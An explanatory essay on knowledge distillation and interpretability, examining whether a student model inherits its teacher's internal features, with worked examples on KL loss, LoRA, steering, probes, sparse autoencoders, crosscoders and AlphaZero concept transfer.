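# Whether a student model can learn a teacher's internal concepts through distillation

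## Distillation and features as directions

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it for compression, replacing a very large network, or a group of networks whose predictions they averaged, with a smaller one that could do much of the same work and cost less to run. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distilling language models, traces the idea to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 trained student classifiers on synthetic data from their teachers. Developers of language models now use distillation more broadly. Often they have only the teacher's text, because the companies that sell access to proprietary models don't release the weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

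A neural network computes its answer through many intermediate steps. Interpretability researchers, who study those steps, have found that many concepts a network can use, such as "this text is French", have an identifiable internal representation, which they call a feature. A student may learn to give the same answers as its teacher but compute them differently. Whether the student has also learned the teacher's features, and how to check this, depends on how it was trained and on what a feature is.

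### The distillation loss

A network that sorts pictures into classes ends its computation with one score per class. A standard function, the softmax, turns these scores (the logits, $z$) into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The final layer of a language model likewise computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into a new set of probabilities at each position in the text.

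Ordinary training gives the model one correct label per picture. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) instead gave the student the teacher's probabilities for every label, because the probabilities of the wrong answers also carry information. They point out that a model is very unlikely to label a picture of a BMW as a garbage truck, but even less likely to label it as a carrot. The ratios between these small probabilities reflect how the teacher generalises.

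The student's loss, the number that training drives down, is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities. With $p$ for the teacher's and $q$ for the student's,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. For example, the teacher might assign a picture the probabilities 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for fox and 0.05 for rabbit, while the student, partway through training, assigns 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30.

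| Class | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the loss | Student minus teacher | Student minus the bare label "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.236 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Fox | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.056 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Rabbit | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.090 | +0.25 | +0.30 |

The contributions add up to a loss of about 0.20. The last two columns give the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the student's logits, and training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. Hinton and colleagues show that the gradient at temperature 1 is the student's probability minus the target. Training on the teacher's probabilities therefore raises the logits for cat and fox and lowers the logit for rabbit. Training on the bare label would lower the logit for fox as well, and the student would lose the information that this cat looks somewhat like a fox.

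The order of the two distributions matters. With the student's probabilities first, the same numbers give about 0.32. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, notes that the choice of reference distribution influences how the student aligns with the teacher.

When a teacher is very confident, its tiny probabilities barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore raised the temperature for both networks during training. At $T = 2$, the teacher's 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. At very high temperatures, the gradient becomes proportional to the difference between the two networks' logits (once each set has an average of zero), so distillation amounts to matching the logits directly. Where correct labels exist, practitioners usually train on them too. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the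 standard loss as the ordinary loss on the label plus a constant times the KL term.

An early experiment by Hinton and colleagues suggests how much a student can learn from a teacher's outputs alone. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained on labels made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised all but 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and all but 14 after they raised the bias for that class, a constant that the network adds to the class's score. They chose the size of this correction on the test set itself, which makes the second figure look better than it should. Even so, the student had learned a good deal about what a 3 looks like from the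 teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. These results don't show whether it detects a 3 in the same way as the teacher.

Text offers a choice of training signal. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, compared two versions. In word-level distillation, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends reading as token-level for today's models, the student matches the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at every position. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher writes complete texts and the student trains on them as if they were ordinary data. If the texts come from random sampling, the loss is

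$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \text{teacher}}\left[-\log p_{\text{student}}(t \mid s)\right]$$

where $s$ is the prompt and $t$ a complete output. This equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole texts, plus a constant that the student cannot influence.

However, each sample is only one draw from the teacher's probabilities. In the cat example, a sampled label would be "fox" a quarter of the time, so the student would need many samples to estimate the 0.25 that the full probabilities give directly. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information*, argue that soft labels contain more information per example than hard ones and should allow faster learning. More information per example does not always produce a better student. Kim and Rush trained students on the teacher's highest-scoring sentence, found with a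 search procedure. That sentence held only about 1.3% of the teacher's probability in the German–English pair, yet these students did better than the word-level ones on English-to-German translation.

### Where the student starts

The outcome also depends on the student's starting point. Hinton and colleagues' student digit recogniser started from random weights, so there is no reason to expect the fifth unit in one of its layers to play the same role as the fifth unit in the teacher's layer. The layers also differ in size, with 800 units each in the student and 1,200 in the teacher.

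A smaller student can start with some of its teacher's weights. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) distilled a 12-layer version of the language model BERT into students with 6 and 3 layers. They initialized the students' layers with weights from some of the teacher's layers.

Teacher and student can also start from the same weights, which is called a shared initialisation. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) turn an existing model, such as the open model Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, into a teacher by giving it a system prompt (a standing instruction ahead of the conversation) such as "You love cats." The teacher then writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers fine-tune, or train further, a second copy of the original model on those sequences. This copy is the student. The researchers measure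 what fine-tuning has changed by comparing the student with the untouched original, called the reference model.

In their main experiments, Blank and colleagues do not retrain all of the student's weights. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised to make fine-tuning cheaper. Much of a network's work consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W_0$ and trains a correction to it:

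$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than either dimension. $B$ starts at zero, so the student begins as an exact copy of the reference model. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8, which Blank and colleagues use, adjusts about 197,000. For any input, the correction is a combination of the $r$ columns of $B$, so LoRA can shift the output of each matrix along at most $r$ independent directions.

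This restriction often reduces performance only slightly. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind when the data exceed the capacity of the added matrices. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that even when the two methods perform equally well, they produce weight matrices with very different structure.

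### Activations and directions

A network computes in layers, and each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, its activations. A list of $d$ numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space of $d$ dimensions. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token has such a vector. Each layer computes something from that vector and those of earlier tokens, and adds the result back:

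$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + \Delta_\ell$$

where $\Delta_\ell$ is the output of layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The logits come from its final value, and whatever one layer adds remains available to the layers after it unless something cancels it.

Most research on transferred features is based on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. If so, the concept is more strongly present the further an activation $h$ extends along some vector $v$. The dot product $h \cdot \hat{v}$ measures that extent, where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. Earlier researchers have isolated such directions, and Blank and colleagues list one for refusing requests and others for the personas that a model can adopt.

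Difference of means is the simplest recipe for finding such a direction. Researchers record activations at a chosen layer on inputs that have the concept and on otherwise similar inputs that lack it, average each set, and subtract:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept present}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept absent})$$

If the two sets are French and English versions of the same sentences, the subject matter largely cancels, and $v$ contains the difference in language along with any other difference between the sets, such as length if the French sentences are longer. Blank and colleagues obtain the teacher's vector by running the reference model on the same prompts twice, once with the instruction to love cats and once with a neutral system prompt. They obtain the student's vector by comparing the fine-tuned student with the reference model, both under the neutral prompt.

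Some features are not single directions. In some language models the days of the week lie around a circle, so representing them takes a plane, and no single direction is enough to identify the day. Subtracting two averages also almost always yields a vector, whether or not it is useful. Blank and colleagues computed vectors for 16 animals, and for four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) adding the vector to Qwen's activations never produced a preference for the animal. The model may represent a liking for those animals in another form, or only weakly.

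### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a concept from a layer's activations. If it predicts accurately on new inputs, the layer contains information about the concept, but the network may not use that information. For example, a probe might recover the length of a sentence from activations even though length doesn't affect the model's answer.

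In steering, a researcher replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, then continues the computation and observes the output. If a model answers English questions in French when the "French" vector is added, the direction affects behaviour. Adding a large enough vector in any direction can disrupt a model, so a careful test also includes random vectors of the same length.

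Ablation removes the component along a direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

Setting an activation's component along a direction to zero can make the model behave oddly for reasons unrelated to the concept, because zero may be an unusual value for that component. Blank and colleagues therefore test a student by replacing its component with the reference model's, which undoes only what fine-tuning changed along that direction. A direction is causal if changing the component along it, while keeping the rest of the activation fixed, alters the model's behaviour in the way we would expect from the concept.

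Researchers can also search for features without choosing the concepts beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training loss penalizes reconstruction error and the number or strength of the directions used. Researchers then interpret a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. Even if the reconstruction is good, the original network may not compute with those directions.

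The dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has dimensions because networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. An activation of 1 along one direction then registers as −0.5 along each of the others, but this error does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together. Overlap complicates steering and ablation because changing one feature also affects the features that overlap with it.

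None of these internal quantities appears in the distillation loss. Fang and colleagues write that classical distillation matches only the teacher's final output distribution and ignores much of the information in its internal computations. Two students with the same output probabilities have the same loss, however different their activations. The loss still affects the student's internal computations, because its gradient passes back from the logits through every layer and adjusts the weights to improve the match. But apart from whatever the two networks share in their starting weights, a direction in the teacher can influence the student only through its effects on the teacher's outputs. What in those outputs, if anything, would lead training to reproduce that direction rather than another arrangement that gives the same outputs?

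## What it can mean for a feature to transfer

Researchers can mean several things when they write that a student has inherited a concept from its teacher, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another. For example, a teacher might represent "this text is French" along a direction in one of its layers. At least four claims about its student are then possible, and each adds a requirement to the ones before it.

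| Claim | What it asserts about the student | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | It responds to French text as the teacher does | Outputs of both models on the same inputs |
| Readability | Its activations contain the information that a text is French | A probe that works on new texts |
| Correspondence | Some map turns its representation of French into the teacher's | Activations of both models on the same inputs, and a map that also fits new ones |
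| Causal role | The corresponding direction affects its outputs as it does the teacher's | Steering or ablation in both models |

### The same answers with different information

Two networks can agree on every input while only one of them keeps a given piece of information. Suppose a teacher and a student both output the larger of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. In its last layer before the output, the teacher stores $b$ and the amount by which $a$ exceeds it (zero if it doesn't), then adds the two:

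$$\max(a,b) = b + \max(a-b,\,0)$$

The student stores the average of the two numbers and half the distance between them, and adds those:

$$\max(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

For the input (5, 3), the teacher's layer holds 3 and 2, and for (3, 5) it holds 5 and 0. A probe can determine whether the first number was larger by checking whether the second entry is positive. The student's layer holds 4 and 1 in both cases, so no probe on that layer, however powerful, can recover which number was larger. The student's earlier layers still contain the answer, because the input does, so a claim that a feature is readable should specify the layer.

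Trained students rarely match their teachers this exactly. Researchers usually compare models by an average score, which constrains their internal computations even less. In *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on ordinary labels, on labels blended with a uniform distribution, and by distillation. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 69.94%, 70.13% and 70.80%, respectively. They then counted the units in the last convolutional layer whose strongest activations overlapped with image regions that people had labelled with a concept, such as an object or a texture. They found 275, 219 and 312 such units, respectively. These counts support a narrow claim of readability, since they cover only the labelled concepts and miss any concept that the layer spreads over many units.

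*Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (Cheng, Rao and colleagues, 2020) counts, without human labels, the image regions about which a layer discards relatively little information. This measure also relates to readability, but more loosely, because it shows that the layer keeps information from a region but not which concept the network forms from it.

Even the claim about behaviour depends on what researchers measure. *ReJump* (2025), which analyses the structure of the reasoning that language models write before answering, reports that models with similar final performance can reason in significantly different ways. A match in written reasoning can be ambiguous too. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), Kim, Jung and colleagues distilled small students from teachers that write long solutions full of second thoughts such as "wait". Teachers that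 reflected less also wrote shorter solutions, and the students' outputs changed in both ways at once, so the outputs alone could not show whether a student had learned to reflect or to write at length.

### Maps between two models

A probe of the student uses only the student's activations, so it cannot establish that the student's representation resembles the teacher's. For example, a student might store only whether a text is French, while the teacher's activation along its French direction increases with the share of the text that is French. A yes-or-no probe would succeed on both models, but no map could recover the teacher's graded value from the student's yes-or-no value.

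A good probe score can show that a model carries enough information to detect a concept, but it doesn't guarantee that the model has a feature dedicated to that concept. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tried to detect 1,500 two-word phrases from a language model's neurons (individual units). The average score was 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the neuron selected for each phrase almost never activated most strongly on that phrase. Features from a learned dictionary did so for 75.6% of the phrases.

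Whether two representations correspond also depends on which maps between them researchers allow. A sufficiently flexible map could compute a text's language from whatever traces of the words remain in the student's activations, so a match would reflect the map's abilities more than the student's. Researchers therefore restrict the map, for instance to a reordering of the coordinates, a rotation or an invertible matrix (the relation that a theorem guarantees for certain models with identical outputs). Even a linear map can overfit. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, some matrix will map any 4,000 linearly independent student activations exactly onto 4,000 teacher activations, even if the two sets are unrelated. Only a test on new inputs can show whether such a map has found a real relationship.

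The need for a map is clearest in a small example. The teacher's layer stores two values as $(a, b)$, the student's layer stores the same values as $(b, a)$, and both models output $a$. The teacher's direction for $a$ is then $(1, 0)$ and the student's is $(0, 1)$. Their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors after scaling each to length 1, is

$$\cos = 1 \times 0 + 0 \times 1 = 0$$

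By this measure the directions have nothing in common. With $a = 3$ and $b = 7$, steering gives a different picture:

| Change to the layer | Teacher's layer | Teacher's output | Student's layer | Student's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 7) | 3 | (7, 3) | 3 |
| Add 2 along (1, 0) | (5, 7) | 5 | (9, 3) | 3 |
| Add 2 along (0, 1) | (3, 9) | 3 | (7, 5) | 5 |

Each model's own direction for $a$ raises its output by 2. The teacher's direction has no effect on the student's output, because in the student it changes $b$, which the output doesn't depend on. A high cosine can therefore mislead as badly as a low one. The vector $(1, 0)$ has a cosine of 1 with itself, but it changes $a$ in the teacher and $b$ in the student. The correct comparison first swaps the coordinates, which turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, and then checks that $(0, 1)$ has the same effect in the student as $(1, 0)$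 has in the teacher.

With other maps, even "the direction for $a$" becomes ambiguous. If the student stores $(a+b,\ b)$ instead, subtracting the second entry from the first recovers $a$, so a probe for $a$ has the weights $(1, -1)$. But raising $a$ by 1 without changing $b$ requires adding $(1, 0)$. Adding the probe's weights would raise $a$ by 2 and lower $b$ by 1. Researchers comparing two models should therefore use probes for both or steering vectors for both.

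Raw cosine is informative only when the two models share a coordinate system. They are likely to share one when both start from the same weights and training changes those weights little, as with Blank and colleagues' students, but not when the student starts from its own random weights, like Hinton and colleagues' digit recogniser. When they do share one, even a moderate cosine can be strong evidence that two directions are related, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016.

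### A shared direction with a different effect

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, describe two models that share a representation but use it differently. They studied the language model Llama-3.1-8B after it was fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before it answers. Unlike the original Llama (the base model), the fine-tuned model often backtracks by writing "wait" and trying another approach.

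The researchers fed the same reasoning texts to the base and fine-tuned models and computed a difference-of-means vector for each, using tenth-layer activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each moment of backtracking. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one to the fine-tuned model made it backtrack more, and the base model's vector worked about as well as the fine-tuned model's own. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

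Ward and colleagues compared a student with its own earlier state and did not examine DeepSeek-R1, but in any pair of models, a matching direction can have an effect in one and none in the other. Their result also complicates the order of the four claims, because the direction caused backtracking but was a poor probe for it. It was present across much of the text, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. They suggest that it is one of several signals that jointly trigger backtracking. They studied only one distilled model, and adding random noise also increased the number of "waits", though much less than their vector did.

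### Three ways to arrive at the same student

Suppose a student passes every test, so that its direction corresponds to the teacher's and serves the same function. Distillation may have created the feature, or the reference model may already have had it and training may only have led the student to activate it more. The student might also have learned the feature from the same data without the teacher. The finished student can look the same in all three cases, so researchers need evidence from other models to tell them apart.

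To find out whether the feature existed before the student's training, researchers have to examine the reference model. They can measure how far its activations extend along the direction on the same inputs, and they can steer it along that direction. If steering produces the behaviour, the direction and its effect both predate the training. This is true of the preference for cats in Blank and colleagues' experiments, because its vector came from the reference model.

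A failure to find the feature is weaker evidence, since the search may have missed it. A claim that training created a feature therefore requires searching the reference model with a method shown to find comparable features there. It also requires a definition of the feature. In Ward and colleagues' case, the representation existed before fine-tuning, but its effect on the output was new. The student already had the feature if the term means only the direction, but fine-tuning created part of it if the term includes what later layers do with that direction.

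In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied this question in nine reasoning models. They trained a small sparse autoencoder on each model's reasoning and obtained between 5 and 15 categories of reasoning step. For each category, they looked for a vector that would make the base model produce that kind of step. They then generated solutions with the base model, and wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose which vector to add.

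If the base model already has the necessary mechanisms, this combination should perform nearly as well as the reasoning model. It closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model for four models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, but about 11% for four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones.

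The second half of that conclusion goes further than the evidence. A low figure shows that adding a handful of vectors to the base model could not reproduce what distillation had changed. New mechanisms would explain this, but so would an old representation with new connections, like the one Ward and colleagues found, because steering the base model fails in that case too. The figure also varied with model size, from almost zero for the two smallest distilled models to 15–20% for those with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

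To test the remaining possibility, that the teacher was unnecessary, researchers can train a student of the same architecture on the same inputs without a teacher. Cheng and colleagues used such a baseline. However, soft labels might change a student in some general way unrelated to what this particular teacher knows. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2023), Ojha, Li and colleagues therefore added a teacher that lacked the property in question. They trained one image classifier on pictures with randomly altered colours, so that it learned to ignore colour changes, and distilled it into a student that saw only the normal colours. The student gave a picture and its recoloured version the same label 82.1% of the time, against 71.3% for a student without a teacher. When the researchers repeated the distillation with a teacher that had not trained on altered colours,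 agreement was considerably lower. These measurements support a claim about the student's behaviour, and the comparison with the second teacher shows that this behaviour came from what the first teacher had learned.

When the teacher writes the training text, removing the teacher removes the data as well. The closest substitute is to keep the prompts and change the teacher in one respect. Kim and colleagues made a series of teachers by averaging the weights of a reasoning model, $\theta_R$, and a model that answers briefly, $\theta_I$:

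$$\theta_T(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_R + \lambda\,\theta_I$$

At some point as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, the teachers almost entirely stop reasoning before they answer. All the teachers solved the same 4,000 mathematics problems, and the students trained only on the problems that every teacher solved correctly. The students' weight changes shifted most at the point where the teachers stopped reasoning. The solutions also shortened most at that point, so the experiment had not yet separated the effects of the two changes.

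In the first step of one series of teachers, the solutions halved in length but the teacher still marked off its reasoning from its answer, and the students kept about half of a set of weight directions tied to reflective writing. In the next step the teacher stopped reasoning, and the students lost about 2.5 times as much of that set for the same proportional shortening. This suggests that the directions were tied to more than length. However, this is a single comparison, the teacher also wrote far fewer "waits" during the first step, and Kim and colleagues chose the measure for the comparison after they had seen other results.

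### Feature dictionaries disagree about a single model

In all these tests, the researchers chose the concept or behaviour first. Comparing a full list of the teacher's features with a full list of the student's would be more informative. Sparse autoencoders seem to make this possible, but the list they produce depends on the training run.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations of the same model, changing only the random starting weights. An autoencoder's features have no natural order, so the same feature may be entry 12 in one autoencoder and entry 9,000 in another. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back into the reconstruction. For each kind of vector, they found the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest average cosine similarity.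 They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with 131,000 features shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features had clear interpretations, so they were not just noise.

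If a researcher trains one dictionary on the teacher and another on the student and finds that 30% of the features match, the researcher can't tell from this how much the two models differ, because two dictionaries trained on the same model can match just as poorly. The comparison needs a baseline, such as the percentage of features that match between two dictionaries both trained on the teacher.

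Dictionary size also matters, because in a larger dictionary several specific features may replace a general one. Paulo and Belrose mention a feature for words that start with L, which can appear alongside a more specific one for the word "lion". The general feature may then stay inactive on "lion". If the teacher's dictionary is larger than the student's, this splitting can make the student seem to lack features that it represents more coarsely.

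Smaller dictionaries are more stable. Venhoff and colleagues retrained a dictionary of only 15 features five times from different starting points, and on average 93.3% of the features matched between runs. However, such features are broad, covering whole types of reasoning step. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied much larger transcoders, which are dictionaries that imitate what part of a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. About 30% of the features recurred in a second training run when the dictionary had some 32,000 entries, but only about 2% did when it had a million.

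In the smallest transcoder, more than three quarters of the recurring features each closely matched a single neuron of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only features of this kind are stable. Their counts support this better for small dictionaries than for large ones, since with a million entries just over half of the recurring features matched no neuron. Still, features tied to individual neurons would be easier to compare between models that start from the same weights, where the neurons line up, than between models that don't.

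### Crosscoders

One way around the matching problem is to train a single dictionary on both models. A crosscoder reads the activations of two models on the same text and reconstructs both from one list of features. For a base model and the chat model that developers made from it by fine-tuning, the reconstructions are, apart from constant terms,

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

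Feature $j$ has a single activation $f_j$ for both models but a separate direction $d_j$ in each, so the method can match features between models that don't share coordinates. If the feature's direction in the base model shrinks to length zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Researchers have interpreted such features as the ones that fine-tuning introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that many of these differences are artefacts of the training loss. Like a sparse autoencoder, the original crosscoder pays a penalty for the features it uses, here proportional to

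$$f_j \left( \|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| \right)$$

for every feature, on top of the squared reconstruction error. The penalty can erase a weak feature. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.15 to the base model's, and the penalty is 0.4 times the reconstructed length. The total loss is lowest when each reconstructed length is 0.2 below the true one, or zero if that would be negative. The crosscoder therefore learns 0.8 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, and a feature that both models have looks exclusive to one.

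A second artefact can arise even when the feature is equally strong in both models. The loss is the same for one shared entry as for two separate entries, one for each model, so minimising it does not favour the shared entry, which is the correct description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which one entry was labelled as belonging only to the chat model and the other only to the base model, even though their cosine similarity was 1.

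Their check, Latent Scaling, takes a supposedly exclusive feature and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations, then divides that by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 if the feature is exclusive to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the example above it would be 0.15. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most failed the check. A different loss, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising their lengths, largely removed the problem, because using two entries where one would do takes up one of the limited places.

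Minder and colleagues also tested whether the improved crosscoder's exclusive features affect the output. They took the 3,176 features that looked most specific to the chat model, added half of them at a time to the base model's activations, and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. Adding the more specific half reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's own predictions by 50% over the first nine tokens measured, while adding the less specific half reduced it by 6%. They acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now activates on different inputs.

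In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, the first crosscoder study of such models, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared three Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters) with their base models. They trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on activations from the middle of each model, using a mixture of R1's reasoning and ordinary text. Most features had directions of similar length in the base and the distilled model. The features that appeared almost exclusively in the distilled models included some for self-correction, often around the word "wait", and some for checking a calculation.

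To test whether such features affect behaviour, Baek and Tegmark chose features that were stronger in the distilled model and active on words like "wait", "therefore" and "alternatively", then set them to zero. This sharply lowered the distilled model's logits for those words but barely changed the base model's. Steering with single features also changed how the distilled model reasoned. One feature made it repeatedly check its answer to "What is 5-1?", and another, a feature for drawing conclusions, made it reason more briefly. Some base-model features were also active on reasoning text, but steering with them did not make the base model correct itself more. Baek and Tegmark think these features merely detect the word "wait".

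These results, particularly those from steering, are good evidence that the features are causal within the distilled models. The contrast with the base models is less secure. Baek and Tegmark used the same kind of length penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, so some of the features that seem exclusive to the distilled models may also exist in the base models. The ablation also removed features chosen for being stronger in the distilled model, so a larger effect there was likely from the start. And because the selection relied on a few marker words, the features may have more to do with those words than with reasoning. Kim and colleagues cite work by Ma and others in which many supposed reasoning features responded to a few such words inserted into text without reasoning.

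Baek and Tegmark also looked at analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", whose four words form a parallelogram in activation space if a model represents the relation consistently. The 14-billion-parameter distilled model formed better parallelograms than its base model for every type of relation they tried, but at 1.5 billion parameters the base model generally did better. They take this to suggest that larger distilled models organise their representations more regularly. Like Ward and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues, they did not record the teacher's activations, so these experiments show what changed in the students, but not whether R1 organises its representations similarly or represents self-correction in a corresponding way.

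## Learnability as teachability: the AlphaZero test

One way to test whether a student can learn a concept is to try teaching the concept to the student. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues built such a test for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). A revised version appeared in the journal PNAS as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

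Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, where knowledge is information that helps to solve a task and a unit contains nothing irrelevant to that task. Someone who has grasped the concept of a beak, for example, can use it to identify the beaks of birds they have never seen. To test a candidate concept, they teach it to another agent and check whether the agent gets better at a task that requires it. Under this test, something AlphaZero uses would not count as a concept if no available student could learn it.

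### From lines of play to a vector

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and produces a policy (a probability for each possible move) and a value (an estimate of the game's result). Before it moves, AlphaZero runs Monte Carlo tree search, which uses both outputs to explore possible continuations. The search ends with one preferred line of play and many worse ones.

Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero preferred a line for a reason, and that the reason corresponds to a direction in one of the network's layers. They record the layer's activations at each step $t$ of the preferred line ($z_t^+$) and of a worse line ($z_t^-$). They then look for a vector $v$ along which the preferred line always extends at least as far:

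$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t$$

The quantity $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Minimising it tends to set most entries to zero, which is how the method makes the concept a minimal unit. The optimisation problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also globally best. In practice the inequality needs a positive margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it with the smallest possible norm, zero.

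For example, suppose a layer has three units, and their activations in the preferred line exceed those in the worse one by $(2, 1, 0)$ at the first step and $(2, -1, 1)$ at the second. With a margin of 1, the solution is $v = (0.5, 0, 0)$, which gives exactly 1 at both steps. It uses only the first unit, which is higher in the preferred line at both steps. The second unit is higher at one step and lower at the other, and the third differs only at the second step.

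AlphaZero may also prefer a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, and for those cases the researchers reverse the inequality. They drop pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also add worse lines that branch off from later points in the preferred one, which gives more inequalities, so fewer vectors satisfy them all. Many vectors usually still do, because a line of play supplies far fewer inequalities than the layers have dimensions (16,384 in one of the layers they used). Some of these vectors fit only the position they came from.

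The researchers chose layers and positions to find concepts that human players don't already have. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent directions that each set of activations spanned. AlphaZero's games spanned more directions than the human games in layer 19 (8,269 against 7,857) and in layer 23, which belongs to the policy (6,771 against 6,544), so the researchers searched for concepts in these two layers. They also concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart in playing strength, disagreed about the best move, to find concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training.

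The researchers then use each vector $v$ to select teaching positions, which they call prototypes of the concept. They run AlphaZero's search on new positions and keep those whose preferred and worse lines satisfy the same inequalities for $v$. In one prototype, White's queen and rook point at an exposed black king, and most players would press the attack by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies.

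### Teaching an earlier AlphaZero

The student has to understand chess without knowing the concept. A network with random weights could not learn the game from a few prototypes, so Schut and colleagues used checkpoints, which are copies of AlphaZero's weights saved during its training. They measured how often a checkpoint's most probable move was the same as the finished network's:

$$A(s, E) = \frac{\text{positions in } E \text{ where student } s \text{ and the teacher have the same top move}}{\text{all positions in } E}$$

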